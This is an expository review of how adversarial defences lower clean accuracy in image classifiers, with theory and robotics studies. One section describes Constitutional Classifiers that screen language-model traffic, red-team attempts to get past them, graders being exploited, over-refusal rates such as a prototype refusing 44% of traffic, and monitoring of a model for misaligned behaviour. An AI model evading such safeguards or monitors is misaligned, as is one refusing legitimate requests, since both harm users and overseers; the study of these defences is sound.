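Papers on robust classifiers usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy but not the clean accuracy of a comparable undefended model, so readers cannot tell how much the defence lowered clean accuracy. The measured drop also depends on which undefended model is used for comparison. The most robust ImageNet classifier on the RobustBench leaderboard has 78.80% clean accuracy, which is 12.2 points below the best undefended model but 3.8 points below the median one.

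A developer who can use any model should compare a defended model with the best undefended one. The accuracy gap then includes the effects of differences in design, size and training data, as well as the effect of the defence. Comparing with the best undefended model from the same year removes only the advantage of later progress. Comparing with an undefended model of the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers) comes closest to isolating the effect of the defence.

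### The leaderboard models

In July 2026, *VanillaBench* made all of these comparisons for the 186 defended models that RobustBench listed in four settings. It took the undefended accuracies from Papers with Code, a website that tracks published results. For the architecture comparison, it took them from model libraries and the papers that introduced each design. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy the defended models lost on average, compared with each kind of undefended model.

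| Setting | Models | Best | Best of same year | Median | Same architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.01 | 11.92 | 11.41 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.71 | 7.70 | 7.11 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.47 | 29.40 | 24.34 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.88 | 17.76 | 9.48 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

Matching defended and undefended models by year makes almost no difference to the accuracy loss, because undefended models had already reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 by 2020. Matching them by architecture reduces the average loss on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks from 12 points to 7.6. That is still a lot for an easy dataset, since the average error rate rises from about 5% to 12.5%. The loss is smallest under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5, which is a much weaker threat because an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image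 about 3.5 times as far in ℓ2 distance.

For 94 of the 184 models with an architecture match, *VanillaBench* found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used the accuracy of a related one. On CIFAR-10, this may make the accuracy loss look slightly too small. The stand-in for the very large WideResNet-70-16 is WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34%, although WideResNet-28-10, also much smaller than WideResNet-70-16, scores 96.0%.

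There seems to be a mistake in the CIFAR-100 comparison. The most robust model has 75.13% clean accuracy, supposedly 20.21 points below its match. That would put the match at 95.34%, which is WideResNet-40-8's result on CIFAR-10, a far easier dataset. Compared with an undefended WideResNet-28-10, which scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, the loss would be 5.6 points. The average loss of 17.47 points is therefore probably too high. The exact matches give an average of 13.96, but there are only ten of them. Some figure captions are also wrong. One lists every robust CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.49%, so the tables are safer to rely on.

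A defended model and its undefended match can have exactly the same architecture but different training. About a quarter of the defended models in the two CIFAR ℓ∞ settings used extra data, which tends to raise clean accuracy. The ImageNet baselines come from the original training recipes rather than later, better ones. Both differences make the defence appear to reduce accuracy less than it does. They may help explain why two defended models were more accurate than their matches, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and by 0.39 on ImageNet.

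The next table shows the most robust model in each setting. All four use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a robust network after training.

| Setting | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Points below best undefended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 21.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 12.2 |

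The most robust published models lose less clean accuracy than average. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ attacks are on average 5.85 points below the best undefended model, compared with 12.01 points for all 98 models. Within a single method, putting more weight on robustness lowers clean accuracy, as the TRADES experiments showed. But better methods, larger networks and more data have raised both clean and robust accuracy.

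The accuracy gap has also narrowed. On ImageNet, defended models published in 2019 were on average 25 points less accurate than the best undefended model of that year. For models published in 2024, the gap was 13.7 points. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 12.4 to 8.1 points. The smallest loss in the main CIFAR-10 setting is 4.27 points, for MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

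The 186 models in this leaderboard data date from 2024 or earlier, so they do not include the CIFAR-10 network that Huang and colleagues trained in 2026 with help from a diffusion model. That network's clean accuracy is 95.13%, 4.4 points below the best undefended model's, but its robust accuracy of 72.03% is lower than MeanSparse's.

### Uneven losses between classes

Accuracy losses in particular classes can be much larger than the average loss. Xu, Liu and colleagues (*To be Robust or to be Fair*, 2020) trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD adversarial training at 8/255. The table shows accuracies for the two hardest and two easiest classes, converted from the published error rates.

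| Class | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Loss | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 23.5 | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 16.9 | 33.6% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 4.3 | 65.7% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 2.9 | 59.2% |

Without the defence, robust accuracy was zero in every class, so each class's robust accuracy with the defence equals its gain. The classes that lost the most clean accuracy also gained the least robustness. A traffic-sign recogniser could therefore have good average accuracy but still often misread a few signs, which an attacker could also easily alter to fool it.

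Adversarial training roughly tripled the error rate for both cats and cars, which suggests that some classes lose more points partly because they had more errors to begin with. But Xu and colleagues proved that the defence can also move the boundary in favour of the easier class. They proved this for a linear classifier and two classes with bell-shaped distributions, one more spread out than the other.

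Suppose inputs are single numbers. The easy class has an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hard class has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The boundary with the fewest errors is at −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class. An attacker who can shift inputs by 1 in effect moves the averages to −1 and 1. The best boundary against this attacker is at 0.24, farther into the hard class. On clean inputs, this boundary raises the hard class's error rate by 6.8 points, to 18.9%, and lowers the easy class's to 1.3%, so the overall error rate rises by only 1.6 points, from 8.5% to 10.1%.

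The theorem cannot fully explain the CIFAR-10 results, because even the easy classes lost some accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found gaps between classes across many datasets, network designs and training schedules, and attributed them partly to shared features that lead the model to confuse one class with another.

Xu and colleagues propose limiting how far any class's error may exceed the average during training. *GF-Score* (2026) lists several later methods, including one that adapts the strength of the training attack to each class. Evening out the classes may lower overall accuracy or robustness, as it did in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* when the weaker classes were given more weight.

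### Fine-tuned models

Many developers now start with a network that someone else trained on a large collection of images, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, a paper at the 2025 ICCV computer vision conference, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tracked robustness during fine-tuning in 231 models, using seven methods. Robustness fell as clean accuracy rose, which is the same conflict that appears when a defence lowers accuracy. They applied no defence, so the study doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by adding one.

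On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, clean accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps under most methods. Accuracy against PGD peaked at about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10%. Li and colleagues think the models first adapt their existing general features and later learn fragile features specific to the new data. Stopping at the peak would not give a developer a usable defence, because the attack limit was only 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

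The conflict between clean and robust accuracy was sharper on harder tasks, such as telling apart 200 species of bird, than on CIFAR-10. It also depended on which weights the method updated. Li and colleagues plotted each method's best combinations of clean and robust accuracy and scored the method by the area under that curve. BitFit, which updates only the constants added in each layer, scored highest on the two CIFAR datasets. Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules, scored highest on the other three, with BitFit within 0.01 of it on each. Updating every weight scored lower than BitFit on all five datasets.

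Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches for a model fine-tuned on photographs, rose at first and then levelled off. It did not conflict with ordinary accuracy, so a developer who worries about unusual inputs rather than attackers may not face this trade-off in fine-tuning.

### Robots

How much a few points of accuracy matter depends on what the classifier controls. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, built a wheeled robot that follows a person. One network recognises the hand gestures that switch the robot on and off, and another steers it using laser distance readings.

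The gesture network received adversarial training with brightness changes limited to 1 or 2 steps on the 255-step scale. The steering network received certified training with interval bounds, to guarantee that it would never output a command to drive forward when the readings showed an obstacle directly ahead. The definition of an obstacle had three levels of strictness. Each version was then tested in seven scenarios.

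| Network and defence | Clean validation accuracy | Result over seven scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Gestures, none | 98.4% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures, limit 1 | 92.8% | 2 misread gestures |
| Gestures, limit 2 | 71.9% | 18 misread gestures |
| Steering, none | 84.7% | 7 completed |
| Steering, level 1 | 76.8% | 5 completed |
| Steering, level 2 | 73.4% | 4 completed |
| Steering, level 3 | 53.2% | 0 completed |

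The gesture network lost 5.6 points of accuracy at the first limit, with no increase in misread gestures. The steering network lost 7.9 points at the first level and failed two scenarios. Where the errors occur matters as well as how many there are. At levels 1 and 2, all the steering failures happened while the robot was driving forward, in situations close to those where the safety rule forbids driving forward.

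Lechner and colleagues concluded that ordinary training produces the best-performing robot. But their test scenarios included no attacker, so they could show only how much the defences reduced performance. An attacker could make the undefended steering network choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres away, but could not do this to the certified versions.

*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022) reports a second attempt by some of the same researchers, using newer methods and 456 models. In a driving simulator, most ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 runs without leaving the road in seasons they had been trained on, but none of the networks trained against strong attacks could drive safely. Adversarial training also worsened driving in autumn and at night, which were missing from the training data.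 For the laser-guided robot, no network with a safety guarantee reached the 80% accuracy the researchers considered necessary.

The gesture results were better, but the measured change in accuracy again depended on which undefended model was used for comparison. After adversarial training, ViT-Large, a transformer with 304 million weights, scored 88.9% on new photographs, 3 points above its own undefended version (85.9%). That was still 5.2 points below the best undefended model, the much smaller ViT-Small, which scored 94.1%.

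Lechner and colleagues concluded that the harm to clean accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. That is hard to reconcile with the gesture task, where ViT-Small had 0.8% robust accuracy and the defended ViT-Large had 89.7%. This gain may be smaller than it looks, because the attack was fairly simple and they measured robustness on images from the original dataset rather than on the new photographs. The driving and steering results support their conclusion much better.

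### Classifiers that screen language-model traffic

Companies that run language models use classifiers to block dangerous requests and replies. The main drawbacks are that these systems also refuse some legitimate requests and require extra computation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published figures for both.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, made most of the training data with language models:

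1. The developers write a "constitution", a list of rules in plain language that says which content is forbidden and which is allowed. For chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden, while explaining high-school chemistry is allowed.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests in all of these categories, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model filters out accidental refusals.
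3. Further steps translate, reword and otherwise transform the texts, and a model generates attempts to get around the safeguards.
4. The developers add a pool of harmless texts and train one classifier on requests and another on replies.

The third step resembles adversarial training, since the classifiers learn from inputs designed to evade them. But an attacker can write anything, so there is no perturbation set and no equivalent of a certificate. The list of allowed content limits the loss of accuracy by supplying harmless examples close to the boundary. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a classifier whose weights anyone can download, follows the same approach, and its rules protect legitimate contexts such as journalism and support for victims.

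An early prototype, designed mainly for robustness, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, a rate no company could accept. Sharma and colleagues then greatly expanded the list of allowed content, adjusted the thresholds and used more varied training data. An improved system covering the same topics refused about 1.74% of traffic.

A version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attempts to get around the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware that also reviews screening systems. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so the increase is only about 19 refusals. It was larger for questions about chemistry, just as Xu and colleagues found an uneven effect across image classes. Anthropic deployed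 the classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation with a cascade. A classifier that needs very little computation reads the language model's internal activations during every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then uses both scores to determine whether to refuse. The table compares this system with earlier designs. Computation is relative to the previous generation of classifiers, not to the language model. A serious failure is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

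| System | Relative computation | Production requests refused | Serious failures per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier reading request and reply together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Final system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The previous generation added about a quarter to the cost of running the model, while the final system adds less than 1%. Most of the drop in refusals came from something other than the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The failure rates are uncertain, since the final system's rate is based on a single failure in about 198,000 queries.

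A refusal rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of mistaken refusals should be lower.

Other companies also use cascades to save computation. *Exstill* reports that in Google DeepMind's cascade, a classifier that needs little computation passes about 8% of traffic to a full language model. Together they do better than the language model alone, with roughly a fiftieth of the computation. OpenAI monitors its Astra model for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, and acknowledges that this takes significant computation.

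### Whether anyone measures the benefit

Researchers routinely measure the robust accuracy of image classifiers, but developers also need to know how often attacks happen. Suppose an undefended CIFAR-10 model has 99.5% clean accuracy and fails on every attacked image, while the defended one has MeanSparse's 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. The defended model makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the inputs. With the ImageNet figures, the threshold is about 16%. A spam filter may well face attacks that often, but most photo classifiers probably don't. The defence can still be worthwhile at lower rates if a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake. *VanillaBench* and the robot studies measured neither the frequency of attacks nor the harm they do.

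Even robust accuracy is hard to define for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on attacks and defences has become harder to evaluate since it turned from image classifiers to language models. Researchers could compare image defences under a shared limit on pixel changes, but nobody has found an equivalent for text, and "harmful" has no formal definition.

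Researchers often use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that these judges are less reliable than people, and that many implementations count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the reply is useless. A defence that filters replies with a model similar to the judge can also get a nearly perfect score, because the judge misses the same harmful replies as the filter.

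Anthropic's tests have some of these problems. Language models graded the replies against lists of expected details, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the grading had trouble separating harmless knowledge from usable instructions. They found that the most successful participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers. The test was still serious, since Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system, an estimated 183 took an active part, and rewards of up to $15,000 depended on how many forbidden questions they got it to answer.

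It is also hard to measure how much a defence reduces a language model's usefulness, because people use the model for an open-ended range of tasks, whereas a classifier of photographs has one task and a fixed test set. Rando and colleagues note that a model could be perfectly safe by refusing everything. Refusal rates on real traffic are a sensible measure for a screening classifier, which leaves the language model itself unchanged, but they would not show whether another defence had made the model's answers worse without making it refuse.

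*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that later attacks defeated more than 50 defences published in earlier research. It predicts fewer outside tests of this kind for language models because attacking them takes so much computation. Companies also change their models without notice, so an outside researcher may not be able to repeat a test on the same system.

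## The argument that the data force the trade-off

The measurements show that defended classifiers usually lose clean accuracy, but not why. One explanation is that the data leave no choice. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some features predict the class of an ordinary input, but a permitted change can reverse them.
2. The most accurate classifier for ordinary inputs relies on these features.
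3. A robust classifier cannot rely on them.
4. The robust classifier is therefore less accurate on ordinary inputs, even if both classifiers learn from unlimited data.

A feature can be any number that a classifier computes from an input, such as the brightness of one pixel or the average of many. Most of the dispute concerns the second premise. Networks may rely on fragile features because these are easy to learn, even when other features would work equally well. The data force a loss of accuracy only if no reliable features can replace the fragile ones.

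### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes the data model behind the earlier examples with 10,000 weak coordinates. The model satisfies all three premises. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and each of d weak features equals ηy plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1.

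Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.02. The strong feature is right 95% of the time, and a single weak feature is right only 50.8% of the time. But the average of all the weak features is typically 0.02 for class +1, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with a limit of 0.04 can lower every weak feature of a class +1 input by 0.04. The average is then typically −0.02, and its sign is right 2.3% of the time. The same attacker can hardly affect the strong feature.

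| Features used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| All features, with the best weights for clean inputs | 99.2% | 9% |

A cleverer classifier cannot escape the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if ε is at least 2η, every classifier satisfies

$$\text{clean accuracy}\ge 1-e\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

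With p = 0.95, the fraction is 19. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy therefore has at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% has at most 19%. Robust accuracy also can't exceed clean accuracy, so the highest possible robust accuracy is 95%. Only a classifier with exactly 95% clean accuracy can reach that limit, and its clean accuracy is then 4.2 points below the best possible.

The number 19 is the ratio between the sizes of two groups of inputs that no classifier can tell apart. The larger group is attacked class +1 inputs whose strong feature is correct, and the smaller is unaltered class −1 inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Inputs in both groups have a strong feature of +1 and weak features that average about −0.02. Answering "+1" for both groups gets 19 attacked inputs right for every unaltered input it gets wrong. For inputs with a strong feature of −1, that ratio is much lower.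 The proof doesn't depend on a training set, so more data would not help.

In this model, giving up clean accuracy through adversarial training is the right choice. Tsipras and colleagues proved that when the weak features are slightly stronger (η of at least 0.04 in the example), a support vector machine trained on unlimited ordinary data has over 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, it relies on the strong feature and scores 95% on both.

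They also varied the size of the training set for real images. With few examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST, where it worked like a source of extra examples. As the training set grew, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. This result fits the model's prediction that a loss persists with plenty of data, but it doesn't show what would happen with unlimited data. Carmon and colleagues later narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10 by adding 500,000 images.

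### Fragile features in real images

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier that tells handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on just the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding the weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy but lowered its robustness.

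All three premises clearly hold here, but only for linear classifiers. Mądry and colleagues' deep network lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy on MNIST, so the data force very little of the loss at the usual perturbation size.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, extended the explanation to deep networks. They attributed adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns that are highly predictive but fragile and make no sense to people, and found that such features are widespread in standard datasets. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of these results, concludes that the features cannot be noise or quirks of one training set, because they also help to predict the labels of new, natural images. That would explain why an altered image often fools several networks, since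 each has learned the same useful patterns.

Ordinary networks also seem to become more fragile as they become more accurate. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate ones. In one of its fitted curves, the ℓ∞ change needed to fool a network shrinks by about two-thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. This is only a correlation among undefended networks with different designs.

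These results support the first premise and show that ordinary networks use fragile features, but they don't show that the best possible classifier would need them. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for some dataset, current networks may get much of their accuracy from fragile features, and robust training would then take that accuracy away. They also suggest that using these features, which people ignore, could be why networks beat people on some benchmarks.

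### The constant-pixel experiment

In *A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to raise clean accuracy to see how robustness would change. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images by inserting rows and columns of pixels with a constant value. In the main version, each side became five times as long, so only one pixel in 25 came from the original image. Clean accuracy rose from 90.47% to 95.63%.

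Accuracy under PGD fell from 0.07% to zero. When Bai and colleagues attacked the enlarged images and then reset the inserted pixels to their constant value, accuracy rose to 88.11%. They concluded that the more accurate network had become extremely sensitive to the inserted pixels, and that the attack had worked almost entirely by changing them. They argue that this explains the trade-off geometrically, because training makes the network more accurate by creating steep slopes in the loss just outside the region of the training data.

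The experiment is weak evidence for this because the original network had almost no robustness to lose. The inserted pixels are also the same in every image, so they cannot be the predictive features the argument relies on. They are closer to a blind spot, because they never changed during training.

The recovery after the reset probably overstates robustness too, because Bai and colleagues' attacks did not take the reset into account. An attacker who submits an ordinary image cannot change pixels that the defender inserts later, and would put all the effort into the original ones. A simple ten-step attack still reduced accuracy to 60.02% after the reset, although AutoAttack, normally a much stronger test, left it at 86.25%. In another version, with images only twice as long on each side, clean accuracy was 95.13%, but AutoAttack reduced it to zero even after the reset, so changes to the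 original pixels alone were enough to fool that network.

### Exact trade-off curves

For a few simple kinds of data, researchers have calculated the best possible trade-off. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, did so for a linear model that predicts a number. The features are independent Gaussian variables, and the true label is θ₀·x plus noise with variance σ². The model predicts θ·x, and an attacker can change x by at most ε in ℓ2 norm. Leaving out a scaling factor, the standard risk S and the robust risk S_ε are

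$$S=\sigma^2+\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2,\qquad S_\varepsilon=S+\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|_2^2+2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\|\theta\|_2\sqrt{S}$$

The attacker can always push the prediction a further ε‖θ‖ away from the label, so an error of size r becomes r + ε‖θ‖. Squaring this and averaging gives the second formula.

The most accurate model uses the true weights, θ₀. Each of the best compromises scales θ₀ by a single number between 0 and 1. The table shows the result for one feature with a true weight of 1, a noise variance of 1 and ε = 0.5.

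| Weight | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first step away from the true weight raises the standard risk by 0.01 and lowers the robust risk by 0.12. The robust risk is lowest at a weight of about 0.52, where the standard risk is 23% above its minimum. Javanmard and colleagues proved that adversarial training approaches this trade-off curve as the number of examples per parameter grows without limit, so more data can bring a classifier to the curve but not past it.

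This doesn't show that classifiers lose accuracy. If the model were used only to predict whether the label is positive, multiplying all the weights by 0.52 wouldn't change any predicted label, because every output would keep the same sign.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, solved the problem for actual classification. Two classes form Gaussian clouds of the same round shape, centred on μ and −μ, and the attacker has an ℓ2 limit of ε, smaller than the length of μ. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and a fraction π of the inputs belong to the positive class, the most robust classifier answers "positive" when

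$$\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|_2}\Big)\,x\cdot\mu\;>\;\tfrac12\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Setting ε to zero gives the most accurate classifier for clean inputs. If the classes are equally common, the right-hand side is zero and ε doesn't affect the boundary. The most robust boundary is then also the most accurate for clean inputs.

If one class is rarer, the boundary has to move. In one of Dobriban and colleagues' examples, μ has length 1, ε is 0.5 and the positive class makes up 20% of the inputs. The table gives the accuracies that follow from their formulas. The boundary's position is measured along the line from the negative class's centre, at −1, to the positive class's centre, at 1.

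| Boundary | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, rare class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69, best for clean inputs | 88.8% | 79.2% | 62% |
| 1.39, best under attack | 86.3% | 81.4% | 35% |

The attacker can move each class halfway towards the midpoint, so the input carries less information about the class. The difference in class frequency then matters more, which moves the best boundary past the centre of the rare class. Overall clean accuracy falls by 2.5 points, but accuracy on the rare class falls by 27 points. Xu and colleagues found a similar shift when one class was more spread out than the other.

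Dobriban and colleagues proved that for any classifier, there is a linear classifier at least as good on both measures. A deep network therefore could not achieve a better trade-off than the best linear classifiers, whatever its size or training data.

Accuracy and robustness can conflict even when the classes are equally common. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the most robust linear classifier reduces the size of each coordinate of μ by ε and ignores any coordinate smaller than ε, even if it would help on clean inputs. A third class can also create a conflict. In one example, three classes lie in a row, with 35%, 30% and 35% of the inputs. A classifier that never chooses the middle class is more robust than the most accurate classifier, although it misclassifies at least 30% of clean inputs.

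### Distances between classes

The classes overlap in all of these models, and that overlap may cause the conflict. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues therefore measured how far apart the classes are in real image datasets (*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, 2020). For each image they found the closest training image with a different label. If every such distance is greater than 2ε, an attacker cannot turn images from two classes into the same image.

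| Dataset | Distance needed (twice the usual ℓ∞ limit) | Smallest distance within training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance exceeds 2ε, though SVHN's exceeds it by only about 50%. Yang and colleagues first removed three SVHN images because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet, which groups similar ImageNet classes together, also had a few duplicates and noisy images.

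Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfect robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart and ε is no larger than r. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the closest member. If an attacker moves a cat image by less than r, the altered image is less than r from the cat class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it "cat". They concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification and attributed it to current training methods.

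The proof is sound, but it depends on the distances between all images that could occur, and distances within a sample can be very misleading. Suppose someone drew 50,000 inputs from Tsipras and colleagues' model with 10,000 weak features. Because of the noise, any two of them would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. That is over 50 times the 0.08 required for an attack limit of 0.04, so the dataset would easily pass Yang and colleagues' test. Yet no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new inputs from the same source.

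Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on new data, but they expect high accuracy to be possible because close pairs from different classes are too rare to appear in the test sets. They also object that Tsipras and colleagues' classes overlap, since Gaussian noise has no maximum, and that the theorem applies only when ε is at least 2η. Both points are correct, but distances between individual images cannot show whether photographs contain many weak features like those in the theorem.

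Human performance is better evidence that a robust classifier could exist. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, people would have classified about 90% of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 74% for the best network.

### A tighter limit on the perturbation size

Even when classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist, that classifier may need a more complicated boundary. Suppose class A has a point at (0, 0) and class B has points at (−3, 1) and (3, 1). A straight line separates them. The distance from A to the nearest B point is about 3.16, so a classifier should be able to resist changes of up to half that, 1.58. But the segment between the two B points (their convex hull) passes only 1 away from A. With ε = 1.2, no straight line can keep every permitted version of the points on the correct side, so the boundary has to bend around A.

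Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, applied this idea to images. For each training image, they measured the distance to the convex hull of its nearest neighbours from another class. They proposed the smallest such distance in a dataset as the limit for robust training. The table shows this limit alongside Yang and colleagues' limit measured in ℓ2 norm, which is half the smallest distance between images of different classes.

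| Dataset | Half the smallest distance between classes | Smallest distance to a local hull |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |

The hull distance sets a tighter limit only for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The paper also gives a value of 0.525 for SVHN, without explaining the difference. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is just below the hull distance of 0.578. Under the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker can exceed that distance by changing about a third of the pixels by the full amount.

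The effect of exceeding the limit depends on the true class of the point on the hull. If the point still belongs to the original image's class, the classifier needs a more complicated boundary. If it belongs to the other class or to no class, robust training gives it the wrong label. Most of these points in CIFAR-10 look like badly blurred photographs with no recognisable object, as expected from averages of several images.

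To test the effect of wrong labels, Kienitz and colleagues added 26,608 such averages to the CIFAR-10 training data. Clean accuracy fell when they gave each average the label of the original image, and rose when they gave it the label of the neighbours. On SVHN, clean accuracy fell with either label, so the evidence that wrong labels lower it is mixed.

The tighter limit is also of little use for estimating how much accuracy a defence must lose. Only 132 of the 450,000 combinations of a CIFAR-10 training image and another class fall below Yang and colleagues' limit. Adding the averages for these 132 combinations to the training set had no measurable effect.

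### Whether the usual definition asks for the wrong thing

The standard definition of robustness requires a model to give the same label throughout the perturbation set, even if the true label changes somewhere inside it. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) attributes the trade-off to this requirement. Even a model that gave the exact probability of every label for every input would not minimise the usual robust risk.

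The paper proposes a different measure, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), which compares the model's answer at each altered input with the true label probabilities at that same altered input. Under this measure, a perfect model of the data has no error, so accuracy and robustness no longer conflict.

In Zhang and colleagues' toy case, the correct label alternates between strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips has a robust error of 100% under the usual definition but zero under SCORE. SCORE's result seems right, because the classifier labels every point correctly.

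The new definition makes less sense if the attack doesn't change the true class. Suppose class +1 in Tsipras and colleagues' model is malware. After the attack, the altered file looks more like the legitimate class, and a perfect model of ordinary data would classify it as legitimate. SCORE would count that answer as correct, even though the file would still be malware, because SCORE measures agreement with the ordinary data and an attacked input doesn't come from that data.

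The criticism applies to images only to the extent that small changes alter what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues judged that 727 attacked images, about 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, no longer showed a recognisable object of the original class. The usual definition requires a wrong answer on those images, but a classifier that changes its answer on any of the others has made a real mistake.

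### What happens as the attack limit shrinks

Data that force a trade-off at one value of ε may force a much smaller one at a lower value. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) worked out how quickly the most robust boundary approaches the most accurate one as ε shrinks.

This argument builds on earlier work that treats adversarial training as ordinary training plus a penalty on the length of the decision boundary. The boundary error that TRADES penalises helps to explain why length matters. For small ε, this error comes from a thin strip around the boundary, and the share of the data inside that strip is roughly ε times the boundary's length, weighted by how dense the data are along it. A long, winding boundary exposes more inputs to attack, so the most robust classifier accepts some extra errors to get a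 shorter boundary. It tends to round off corners.

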